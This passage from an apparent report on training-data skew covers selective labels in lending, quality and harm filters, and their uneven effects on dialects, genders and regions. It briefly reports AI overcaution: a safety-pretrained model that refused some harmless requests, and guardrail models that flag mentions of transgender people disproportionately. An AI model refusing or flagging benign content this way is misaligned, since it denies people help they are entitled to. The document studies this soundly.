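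The ratios are more informative, unless the unclassified people in MSCOCO were mostly women or people with darker skin. On the available figures, the hand-annotated dataset is no more balanced by gender and probably less balanced by skin tone. The skin-tone comparison is less certain because annotators agreed much less on skin tone (a kappa of 0.59, even with only two categories) than on gender (0.89).

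This result is less surprising given that MSCOCO's annotators described and outlined what was in the pictures. That work can make captions more accurate, but it doesn't change who was photographed.

### When an earlier decision hides the outcome

Records of decisions about people may include a person but not the outcome that a model needs to learn, because that outcome is known only if the decision-maker says yes. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in medical diagnosis, hiring, policing and child welfare, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

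Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan, and 800 in each group would repay it. The lender approves 800 applicants from A and 400 from B.

| | Approved | Repaid | Rejected | Rejected but would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 720 | 200 | 80 |
| Group B | 400 | 380 | 600 | 420 |

The lender's dataset contains 1,200 loans, and every record is correct. It shows repayment rates of 90% for A and 95% for B, although the true rate among applicants is 80% for both. It leaves out everyone the lender turned away, including 420 people from B and 80 from A who would have repaid. B's higher repayment rate suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lender held B to a stricter standard. The same pattern could arise under a single standard if more of B's approved applicants were very safe borrowers.

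Knowing how many people the lender rejected narrows the possibilities only slightly. B's true repayment rate could be anywhere from 38%, if none of its 600 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 98%, if all of them would have. For A, the range is 72% to 92%. B could therefore be much less reliable than A, equally reliable or more reliable.

Weighting does not solve this. Each approved applicant from B could count 2.5 times, so that the 400 stand for all 1,000. That restores B's share of the dataset but implies that 950 of the 1,000 would repay, when the true number is 800. The estimate would be right only if rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved ones. Correct weights would have to depend on whether each person would repay, which the lender doesn't know for the people it rejected.

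De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that lenders may reject some kinds of applicant every time. In 2012 the American company LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026). About 204,000 of the applications did not meet the company's minimum credit score of 660. None of these led to a loan, so there are no outcomes from them that a correction could weight more heavily.

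A dataset can be misleading even when a group's share of the records looks almost normal. In the consumer lending data that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) examined, people from disadvantaged areas made 21.7% of applications and received 19.7% of loans. Yet in an experiment with simulated outcomes, testing models only on funded applicants gave misleading estimates of their performance on all applicants.

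An auditor who checked all 1,200 loans in the example against bank statements could catch a duplicate or a default entered as a repayment. With the list of applications, the auditor could also see that the lender approved 80% of A and 40% of B. But the auditor couldn't identify the 420 people from either check, because nobody recorded whether they would have repaid. Similarly, someone proofreading a web corpus could find a badly translated page in Javanese but couldn't tell how many Javanese speakers never published anything.

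A lender can observe the missing outcomes only if some applications are decided differently. If loan officers receive applications at random, lenient officers will approve some people whom strict ones would reject, and those loans provide evidence about similar applicants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach, which can't help with applicants whom every officer rejects. A lender could also approve a random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it lent to 60 of the 600 rejected applicants from B, it would expect about 42 to repay and about 18 to default.

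## What do quality filters keep and discard?

A web crawl contains a lot of material that few people would want a model to imitate, such as cookie notices, lists of search terms and broken pages. Developers remove it with quality filters, which usually discard most of the crawl. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filters behind DCLM-Baseline, a public English dataset, to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 2.1% of the text remained.

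### How filters score text

The simplest filters are hand-written rules. The rules for DeepMind's model Gopher, which other developers have copied, drop a document if it is too short, repeats itself too much or contains too many symbols. They also drop it unless common English words such as "the", "of" and "with" occur at least twice. Mohri and colleagues found that this common-word rule alone removed half of the text in their sample, and that the repetition rule alone removed 55%. The common-word rule removes strings of product names, but also almost everything written in languages other than English.

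Other filters compare each page with a reference collection that the developer considers good. OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-3, released in 2020, and Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They took 240 million words from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and a collection of e-books as good examples, and 240 million words of Common Crawl as the contrast. A classifier then learned which short word sequences are typical of each set, without anyone labelling individual pages as good or bad.

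Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give a formula for the score. If the classifier is as accurate as possible and has seen equal amounts of both collections, it gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how common such text is in the reference collection and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. Suppose that short biographies make up 2% of the reference collection and 0.5% of the web. They score 0.8. Sports reports that make up 10% of both score 0.5. Posts in a regional dialect that make up 0.01% of the reference collection and 0.3% of the web score 0.03, and whether they are well written doesn't enter the calculation.

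Perplexity filters use a language model trained only on the reference collection, usually Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how badly that model predicts a document's N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | preceding words))

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. The filter keeps documents with low perplexity, for example the lowest third. Because the filter doesn't compare documents with ordinary web pages, it can disagree with a classifier that uses the same reference text. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) scored websites covering 50 topics with a Wikipedia classifier and a Wikipedia perplexity filter, and the two rankings of topics correlated only weakly (0.38).

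Many recent filters start from a language model's ratings. FineWeb-Edu, for example, consists of the pages in the FineWeb dataset that a small model scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 for educational value. The small model was trained on 450,000 ratings from a larger one, Llama-3-70B, which would have cost too much to run on every page. This filter removed about 92% of FineWeb, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian-led language model that used the dataset. The small model's score is a proxy for the large model's rating, which is a proxy for educational value.

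### How the reference defines quality

A quality filter selects text that resembles a chosen reference collection, so "quality" means something different for each reference. Nait Saada and colleagues used several reference collections to select training text, then tested the resulting models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The models scored best when ARC-Easy itself was the reference. A very strict filter lowered the scores when the reference was a collection of mathematical web pages, probably because the selected text was too specialised. The reference for DCLM-Baseline combines answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with a synthetic set of instructions and responses, so its filter favours pages that read like helpful answers.

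Ratings of educational value also depend on style. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar classifiers rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages scored 2 or less before the rewrite and passed a threshold of 3 after it. In a further test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average rose in all 26 subject areas. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a better-organised page can be easier to learn from.

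Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, to check whether the fault lay with the small classifier or with the language model whose ratings it had learned from. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The gap would probably be smaller for typical pages, since the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. But it suggests that some of the error was already in the language model's ratings.

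What counts as educational also depends on the student one has in mind. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) sorted Romanian web text by level of schooling and found that more than 80% was at primary or middle school level. Filtering by educational value removed most of the preschool and primary material and increased the share of more advanced text. A developer building a tutor for young children would want a filter that did nearly the opposite, keeping the simpler material and removing the more advanced text.

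### GPT-3's filter and high school newspapers

In an early audit of whose writing a quality filter selects, Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Because all the articles came from one genre, the researchers could more easily connect differences in score with the schools' surroundings.

A regression on 968 of the schools estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. A school's average score rose by about 1 percentage point for every 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, for every 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree, and for every doubling of home values. Because these effects add up, the predicted score is about 12 points higher for a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000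 than for an equally large school in a wholly rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

However, the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, other things being equal. Topic had a larger effect. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The regression on schools did not control for topic, so part of the gap between places may reflect what students wrote about. The sample also included only schools that used one website template, which probably excludes the poorest schools and some of the richest.

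The scores would be easier to defend if they tracked some other idea of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues tried three:

- News outlets that fact-checkers consider reliable scored no higher than unreliable ones.
- For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation with the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group.
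- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

A small difference in scores can matter more when a filter is strict. Suppose the scores of groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width, with B's average half a standard deviation lower. A filter that keeps 50% of A's documents will keep 31% of B's, so A's retention rate is 1.6 times B's. If the threshold is raised until only 2.3% of A's documents pass, 0.6% of B's will pass, and the ratio grows to 3.7. GPT-3's filter was less strict because it used the score to set a document's chance of selection instead of applying a fixed threshold, but many later filters do apply one.

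### Ten filters and 10 million websites

Lucy and colleagues extended this kind of audit to the open web. They found 10.3 million English websites with an "about" page and used software to extract the creators' interests, occupations and locations from those pages. They then scored another page from each site with ten filters: Gopher's rules, four classifiers with different reference texts, a perplexity filter and four programs that detect English.

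If a filter removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and treated all groups alike, each group would lose 10% of its pages. With the references used for GPT-3, home inspectors would lose 33% of theirs and estate agents 24%. If that filter instead kept only the highest-scoring tenth, it would keep 38% of news correspondents' pages. Classifiers whose references came from links on Reddit or Wikipedia scored news sites highly, and a classifier that used Wikipedia alone scored research, film and music highly. All five filters with a reference collection gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

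Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had predicted that organisations would do better because they have more money for editing. Also contrary to expectations, a country's average score did not depend significantly on its gross domestic product. This doesn't contradict the effect of home values in the school study, since neighbourhoods within a country can differ without a similar pattern between countries.

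Geography mattered most for the programs that detect English, although every page in the sample had already passed a lenient check for English. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained both English and another language, and others were in English but full of local names that the software misread. Even after the researchers controlled for topic and length, all four programs gave pages from Asia the lowest scores. The study tested each filter separately, but developers usually apply several in sequence.

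### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic detector to look for African American Language (AAL) in 12 public datasets. AAL is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. They found very little AAL in any of the datasets. AAL made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

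RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb-Edu differ in more than their filters, and the RedPajama-v2 figure comes from a sample, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. FineWeb is a better comparison, because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of it. AAL made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so AAL documents were kept at roughly one-thirtieth of the average rate. This estimate is rough because the detector was developed on tweets and mislabels many web pages.

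Even these small numbers may overstate how much the datasets reflect the way AAL speakers write. Three annotators who speak AAL read a sample of texts from C4, another filtered web dataset. They judged that 51% of the texts containing features of AAL were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person, and some of the rest were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect.

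Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters, including quality filters, toxicity classifiers and language detectors, on equal numbers of web texts in AAL and in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAL texts lower average scores. Length may explain part of the difference, because the AAL texts were about a third shorter and Gururangan and colleagues had found that doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points.

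Two of the three exceptions were filters with Wikipedia in their reference, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any AAL. A filter's effect on a dialect is therefore difficult to predict from its reference alone, and developers have to measure it. Eleven of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of everyday AAL conversation than to tweets or song lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so a filter that favours them has few to keep.

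### Image-text pairs and CLIP

For image datasets, developers want captions that describe their pictures, and many website captions don't. The usual filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, u and v. OpenAI trained it so that the lists are similar when the caption fits the image. The filter measures this with cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

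The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. DataComp, a benchmark for selecting image-text data, kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity, which put the threshold at 0.243. It favored this filter because models trained on the resulting data did well on tests such as classifying ImageNet pictures.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated the procedure on 12.8 million pairs. In a sample, 35.5% of captions were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. Filtering would therefore raise the English share to about 57%. OpenAI had trained CLIP on English captions, so a Thai caption may score low only because of its language.

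The researchers then used face-recognition software to guess the gender of the person in each of about 11,000 single-face pictures. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women. Pictures of men passed more often, by 3.8 percentage points, so afterwards there were 63.9% more pictures of men than of women. Hong and colleagues call it "exclusion amplification" when filtering keeps a smaller share of a group that is already scarce. Similarly, languages with few captions in the original data tended to lose a larger share of them.

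A second method guessed gender by comparing each face with a database of people who had stated theirs. It showed a smaller effect, with the surplus of men growing from 26% to 39%. The pattern did not hold for race. Pictures that the software grouped as white were two-thirds of the total, yet they passed less often than those it grouped as Black or Latino. Pictures grouped as Asian passed least often. So filtering can widen existing gaps, but it doesn't always.

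In the same data, captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the average, while captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed much less often than those with other identity words. Neither captions nor guesses from faces show who people actually are. Some differences may come from the websites, which vary in how carefully they describe images, but the rejected pairs are missing from the filtered dataset whatever the cause.

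### The case for filtering

Developers filter data because filtering works, at least when computing power is limited. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models from scratch on 172 billion tokens of web text and found that filtering with a rating prompt like FineWeb-Edu's produced better results on eight common tests than random selection did. This efficiency matters most for languages with less text than English. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, applied increasingly strict filters to 496 million German documents. They then trained models of the same size on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller datasets to reach that total.

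| Filter | Documents kept | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None (random sample) | 100% | 34.35 |
| Coherence | 60.6% | 36.48 |
| Information value | 8.8% | 38.04 |
| Educational quality | 6.1% | 38.62 |
| All three combined | about 5% | 39.24 |

The strictest selection gained 4.89 points over random text even though the model saw the same 28 billion tokens between three and four times. The coherence filter, which removes jumbled text and broken pages, achieved 44% of that gain while keeping more than half of the documents. This suggests developers can get much of the benefit by removing text that nearly everyone would call bad. Removing only that text doesn't guarantee less skew, because a filter for "natural" sentence structure could still reject a dialect. The experiment measured test scores and didn't examine whose German the filters kept.

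Nait Saada and colleagues similarly argue that filtering works mainly by removing bad text. They used a filter to build a reference collection large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it answered 50.1% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. They then used that collection as the reference for a second, stricter round of filtering, and a model trained on the result scored 53.8%. If filtering helped by selecting text that resembles the reference, training on the reference itself should have worked at least as well as training on the filtered text. The researchers advise against using filtering to select a tiny "golden" subset.

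With enough computing power, filtering may become unnecessary. Mohri and colleagues trained models of various sizes on 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl and on five filtered versions. Small models did worst when trained on the unfiltered text, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave better results than any filtered version, even though the test was to predict cleaned-up English and synthetic textbook-like writing. Larger models also handled deliberately added junk well, and most datasets with added documents whose words were in random order eventually gave better results than the original dataset.

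This is the most promising result for reducing skew, since a dataset without a quality filter keeps every group's pages at the same rate. But Mohri and colleagues only extrapolate that using their full collection of 240 trillion tokens without a filter could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ computing operations, far more than developers use today. Their experiments used at most 10 billion tokens. Dropping the filter also leaves in any toxic material and does not undo the crawler's choices.

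A smaller study, *The Magic Correlations* (2026), is consistent with this. On language-inference tests, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, a model with 240 million parameters scored 5.0 points higher when trained on FineWeb-Edu than when trained on the less selective RefinedWeb, but a model with 1 billion parameters scored 4.4 points lower with FineWeb-Edu. A developer who chose a filter by testing it on small models could therefore lose accuracy as well as variety when training a larger one.

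Developers who still need a strict filter could set its threshold separately for each group of sources, as van Oort and colleagues do for Dutch. If the filter passes 2% of all pages, keeping the top 2% from each region would preserve the regions' shares. This method requires knowing where pages come from, which FineWeb-CLaR could establish for only about a quarter of documents. It also would not help dialects or subjects that score poorly within a region.

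### Effects on the trained models

Most of these audits examine which data a filter removes, and fewer studies show how the removal changes a model. Nait Saada and colleagues divided a reference collection into ten parts by score and measured how well models trained on the filtered data predicted each part. As the filter became stricter, predictions improved for the highest-scoring part and became much worse for the lowest-scoring one. If a filter gives low scores to a dialect, a model trained on what remains will probably predict that dialect worse, though the experiment did not test this.

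*FineVision* (2025), a paper on training data for models that process images and text, describes a 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues that compared training on English-only image-text pairs with training on pairs in all languages. The English-only filter raised scores on the usual tests, which centre on Western content, but made the models worse at recognising things from other cultures and at handling images from poorer households. A developer who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the filter was an improvement.

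Better tests would reveal such losses only in the topics they cover. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the topics in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 with those covered by tests of cultural knowledge, region by region. The datasets contained some text for every combination of region and cultural topic, but 21% of the combinations had no test. If a filter removed most of the text for one of those untested combinations, no cultural benchmark in their survey would detect the loss.

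## What is lost when harmful content is filtered out?

A page can be well written and still be hateful or pornographic, so many developers use harm filters as well as quality filters. Harm filters can remove harmless text too, and some groups lose more of it than others.

### How blocklists and toxicity classifiers decide

The simplest harm filter is a blocklist, sometimes of web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes one that schools usually use to control internet access. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries, including some social networks, because their users may post adult material.

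Other blocklists are lists of words. C4, the filtered web dataset mentioned earlier, excludes every page that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", regardless of the page's length or subject.

A toxicity classifier scores the whole text. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on forum comments that annotators had labelled for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the score above which to remove text. Its documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 increases the share of C4 removed from 5% to 39%.

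Word lists and classifiers both have trouble with words that appear in abuse and are also used by the people abused. A pornographic site and a lesbian support group both use the word "lesbian". Some Black speakers use a reclaimed form of a racial slur among friends, and anyone who reports abuse may need to quote it. A word list can't tell these uses apart. A classifier can take the surrounding words into account, but it may have learned from examples in which the word was mostly used as abuse.

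Suppose 5,000 of a classifier's 100,000 training comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 300 of the toxic comments and 700 of the non-toxic ones. Of the comments with the word, 30% are toxic, compared with 5% of all comments. The classifier will learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity, although 70% of the comments that contain it are harmless. This can happen even if every label is correct.

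### The C4 blocklist and detoxified GPT-2

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first studies of what a harm filter had removed. The word list used to filter C4 was first used to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene words. Filtering web pages with it cut their number by 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but cut the amount of text by 21%. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

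Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with deletion. In a small sample they read by hand, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore mostly removed what its users wanted removed, but it also deleted pages about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

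The list deleted 42% of the pages that a dialect model classified as African American Language (AAL) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. By the formula for retention rates, this cut AAL's share of pages by about 37%, from about 0.11% to 0.07%. So the crawl and C4's other filters had already left very little AAL for the list to delete. Like the AAL figures for FineWeb, these are rough because the dialect model was trained on tweets.

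Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on such data would perform poorly on text by and about minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found this kind of poor performance after applying four detoxification methods to an already trained GPT-2 model, rather than filtering its original training data. The method closest to data filtering trained the model further on non-toxic comments. The others used a classifier or a second language model to steer or select GPT-2's output.

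One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity (higher is worse) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity on African American Language (AAL) was about three times as high as on white-aligned English for the original model, and almost 400 times as high for the most strongly detoxified version. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models changed the subject more often when a prompt was in AAL.

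Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used by all four methods. Many toxic comments attack minorities, which links identity words to toxicity, and annotators unfamiliar with AAL may misjudge it as toxic. GPT-2 is now an old and small model, so we can't infer much about current chatbots from the size of these effects. But a harm filter trained on similar comments can make the same mistakes when it selects training data.

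### Disagreement between filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that many developers say little about their harm filters. For ten of the models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the developers mentioned no filtering strategy. More recently, the data filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and personal data among the targets but gives no classifier, threshold or removal rate.

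Filters differ in what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of them on Common Crawl text that named people listed in Wikidata. Two toxicity classifiers flagged similar numbers of sentences, 2,649 and 2,155, but the second flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the first did. If the classifiers differed only in strictness, almost all of the smaller set would fall within the larger one. Of the two word lists, the C4 list mostly matched sexual words, while a list of slurs from HateBase matched "slave", "blacks" and, oddly, "married to".

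All five harm filters removed mentions of Western women more often than mentions of Western men. The C4 list had the widest gap, removing 4.2% of the women's mentions and 2.3% of the men's. The list's purpose explains part of this gap, since the Western women whose mentions the filters removed most often were pornographic actors.

The other two filters were quality classifiers, and they were poor substitutes for harm filters. One that used Wikipedia as its reference kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that a harm filter had flagged. One that used OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after quality filtering than before it. Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering also increased toxic output from trained models. They suggest that books may help explain this, because books contain well-edited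 sentences along with a lot of swearing and sex.

### Mentions of transgender people

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers for harmful content during use. The comparison used Common Crawl sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged, first for those mentioning cisgender people (whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth) and then for those mentioning transgender people.

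| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| **Filters** | | |
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| HateBase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Guardrails** | | |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that both filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. All three guardrails fit this conclusion, flagging mentions of transgender people more often, but the C4 word list was the only filter to do so. The HateBase list flagged these mentions less often because it contains few words connected with transgender people.

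The researchers calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged, so the C4 list does not delete 77% of all sentences about transgender people. Calculating the rates this way can create a gap between groups even when the list flags the same share of each group's sentences. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each group and the list flags 200 from each. If other filters flag a further 212 sentences about cisgender people but only 60 about transgender people, the list's rates among flagged sentences would be 49% (200/412) and 77% (200/260).

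The published figures don't quite fit the researchers' description either. The four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, but they would add up to at least 100% if each sentence had been flagged by at least one filter. The table is good evidence that the filters behave differently, but weak evidence of how much text about each group they would remove from a web crawl.

The study also looked for harmful material that filters miss. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was designed to detect. But MD-Judge also put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which most of the filters are designed to detect. Guardrails make mistakes too, so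 some of these labels are probably false positives.

To compare the systems with human judgement, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. One sentence, flagged by the Dolma classifier, described how doctors examine warts. Another described characters in a story, a "baby dyke" and a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

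These percentages aren't error rates for the filters. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and such sentences are probably harder to judge than typical ones. The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but they both chose "keep" so often that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, so kappa was only 0.46. Some decisions are also debatable. For example, the annotators wanted to remove some advertisements for sexual services because the ads presented women as commodities, and to keep others so that sex workers would be represented. A larger and more varied group of annotators might have made different decisions.

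### What filtering achieves

Harm filters make models less toxic. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 that differed only in their harm filter. They measured how often the models produced toxic text. They also tested how well the models recognised toxic text and answered ordinary questions, after further training on each task. The table shows changes relative to a model trained without a harm filter.

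| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7 |
| C4 word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not reported |

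The strictest threshold halved toxic output but modestly reduced the other two abilities. The word list was less efficient than the Perspective classifier because it removed 21% of the data for about the same benefit that Perspective achieved by removing 14%.

However, the researchers used Perspective both to filter the data and to judge the output. If Perspective wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, a model that stops producing that dialect will appear less toxic. Part of the measured benefit may therefore be the harm that Xu and colleagues described.

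In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe ones, and used several judges to rate the outputs. Most of the test prompts were designed to provoke unsafe images. With the original share of 1.2%, the main judge rated 20.6% of the generated images as unsafe. Removing all the training images that this judge had flagged lowered the rate to 16.6%, with no measurable loss of quality. Three other judges ranked the models in the same order. With ordinary prompts, only about 1% of outputs were unsafe, however many unsafe images the training data contained.

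When Friedrich and colleagues filtered more strictly, removing every image that any of four judges had flagged, they lost 14.7% of the collection, but the rate of unsafe generated images fell only to 13.6%. They suggest that a model can combine harmless things it has learned into an unsafe image. The experiment did not test whether the removed images showed some groups more than others.

A developer can also reduce toxicity after the main training, and removing toxic text beforehand may make this harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. When these posts made up 10% of the data, the model's toxicity score on ToxiGen prompts rose from 41.4 to 49.5. But after training on preference data, the model trained with 4chan posts scored 27.5, while the one trained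 on clean data scored 38.9. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. Raising 4chan's share to 15% made little difference (26.9), and at 20% the score was slightly worse (29.3). The models were small, so the result doesn't show that developers of large models should stop filtering, but it weakens the case for very strict filters.

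### Removing less

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. When they used this method to remove medical knowledge, the models kept more of their other knowledge than they did with document filtering. Token filtering might also have preserved much of the long text that C4 discarded because of single words, though they did not test it on toxicity.

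Others separate pages that discuss harm from pages that cause it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents a classifier that labels pages "safe", "topical" or "toxic", so a developer can keep an article about hate crimes while removing hate speech. The distinction is still difficult to make, since most of the pages this classifier wrongly flagged were reports about harmful events.

Rewriting is a third option. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful pages as explanations of the harm. Together with filtering, examples of refusals and warning tags, this reduced the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%, although the trained model also refused some harmless requests. One of the original pages described postcards of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version opens with a parent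 telling a child that people once did "very hurtful things to others". It keeps the subject and adds a moral, but its opening omits the place and the year. Rewriting also replaces the original author's style with a language model's, so it wouldn't preserve a dialect.

### False removals and missed harms

Making a filter's threshold stricter catches more harmful text but also removes more harmless text. Because harmful pages are rare, most removals can be mistakes even when the filter is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pages are harmful, and a filter catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless pages. It removes 585 pages, and 495 of them (85%) are harmless.

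If those 495 pages were spread evenly over all groups and subjects, a model would lose little. The loss is serious when the pages are concentrated in a few groups or subjects, as with C4's AAL pages. People who write in the affected dialect, or who need information about an affected subject, may get worse answers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave lower-quality responses to prompts in minority dialects of English. The paper mentions filtering as one way that models can become worse at such dialects, but its test couldn't show what caused the problem in Rufus.

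When a filter misses harmful content, it can harm the people whom the model insults or stereotypes, those whose private details remain in the data, and users who receive abusive text. Developers are more likely to hear about these failures than about harmless pages removed by mistake, because a user can complain about an insult but can't see which pages are missing from a training dataset. Both errors often harm the same people. A stricter filter removes more abuse of gay and transgender people, but also more of what they have written about their own lives.

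## How much do labels depend on who does the labelling?

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled, so a harm filter can apply its annotators' judgements to billions of pages. Researchers have therefore studied how much labels vary with the annotator, mostly for toxicity, offensiveness and safety.

### Recruiting and paying annotators

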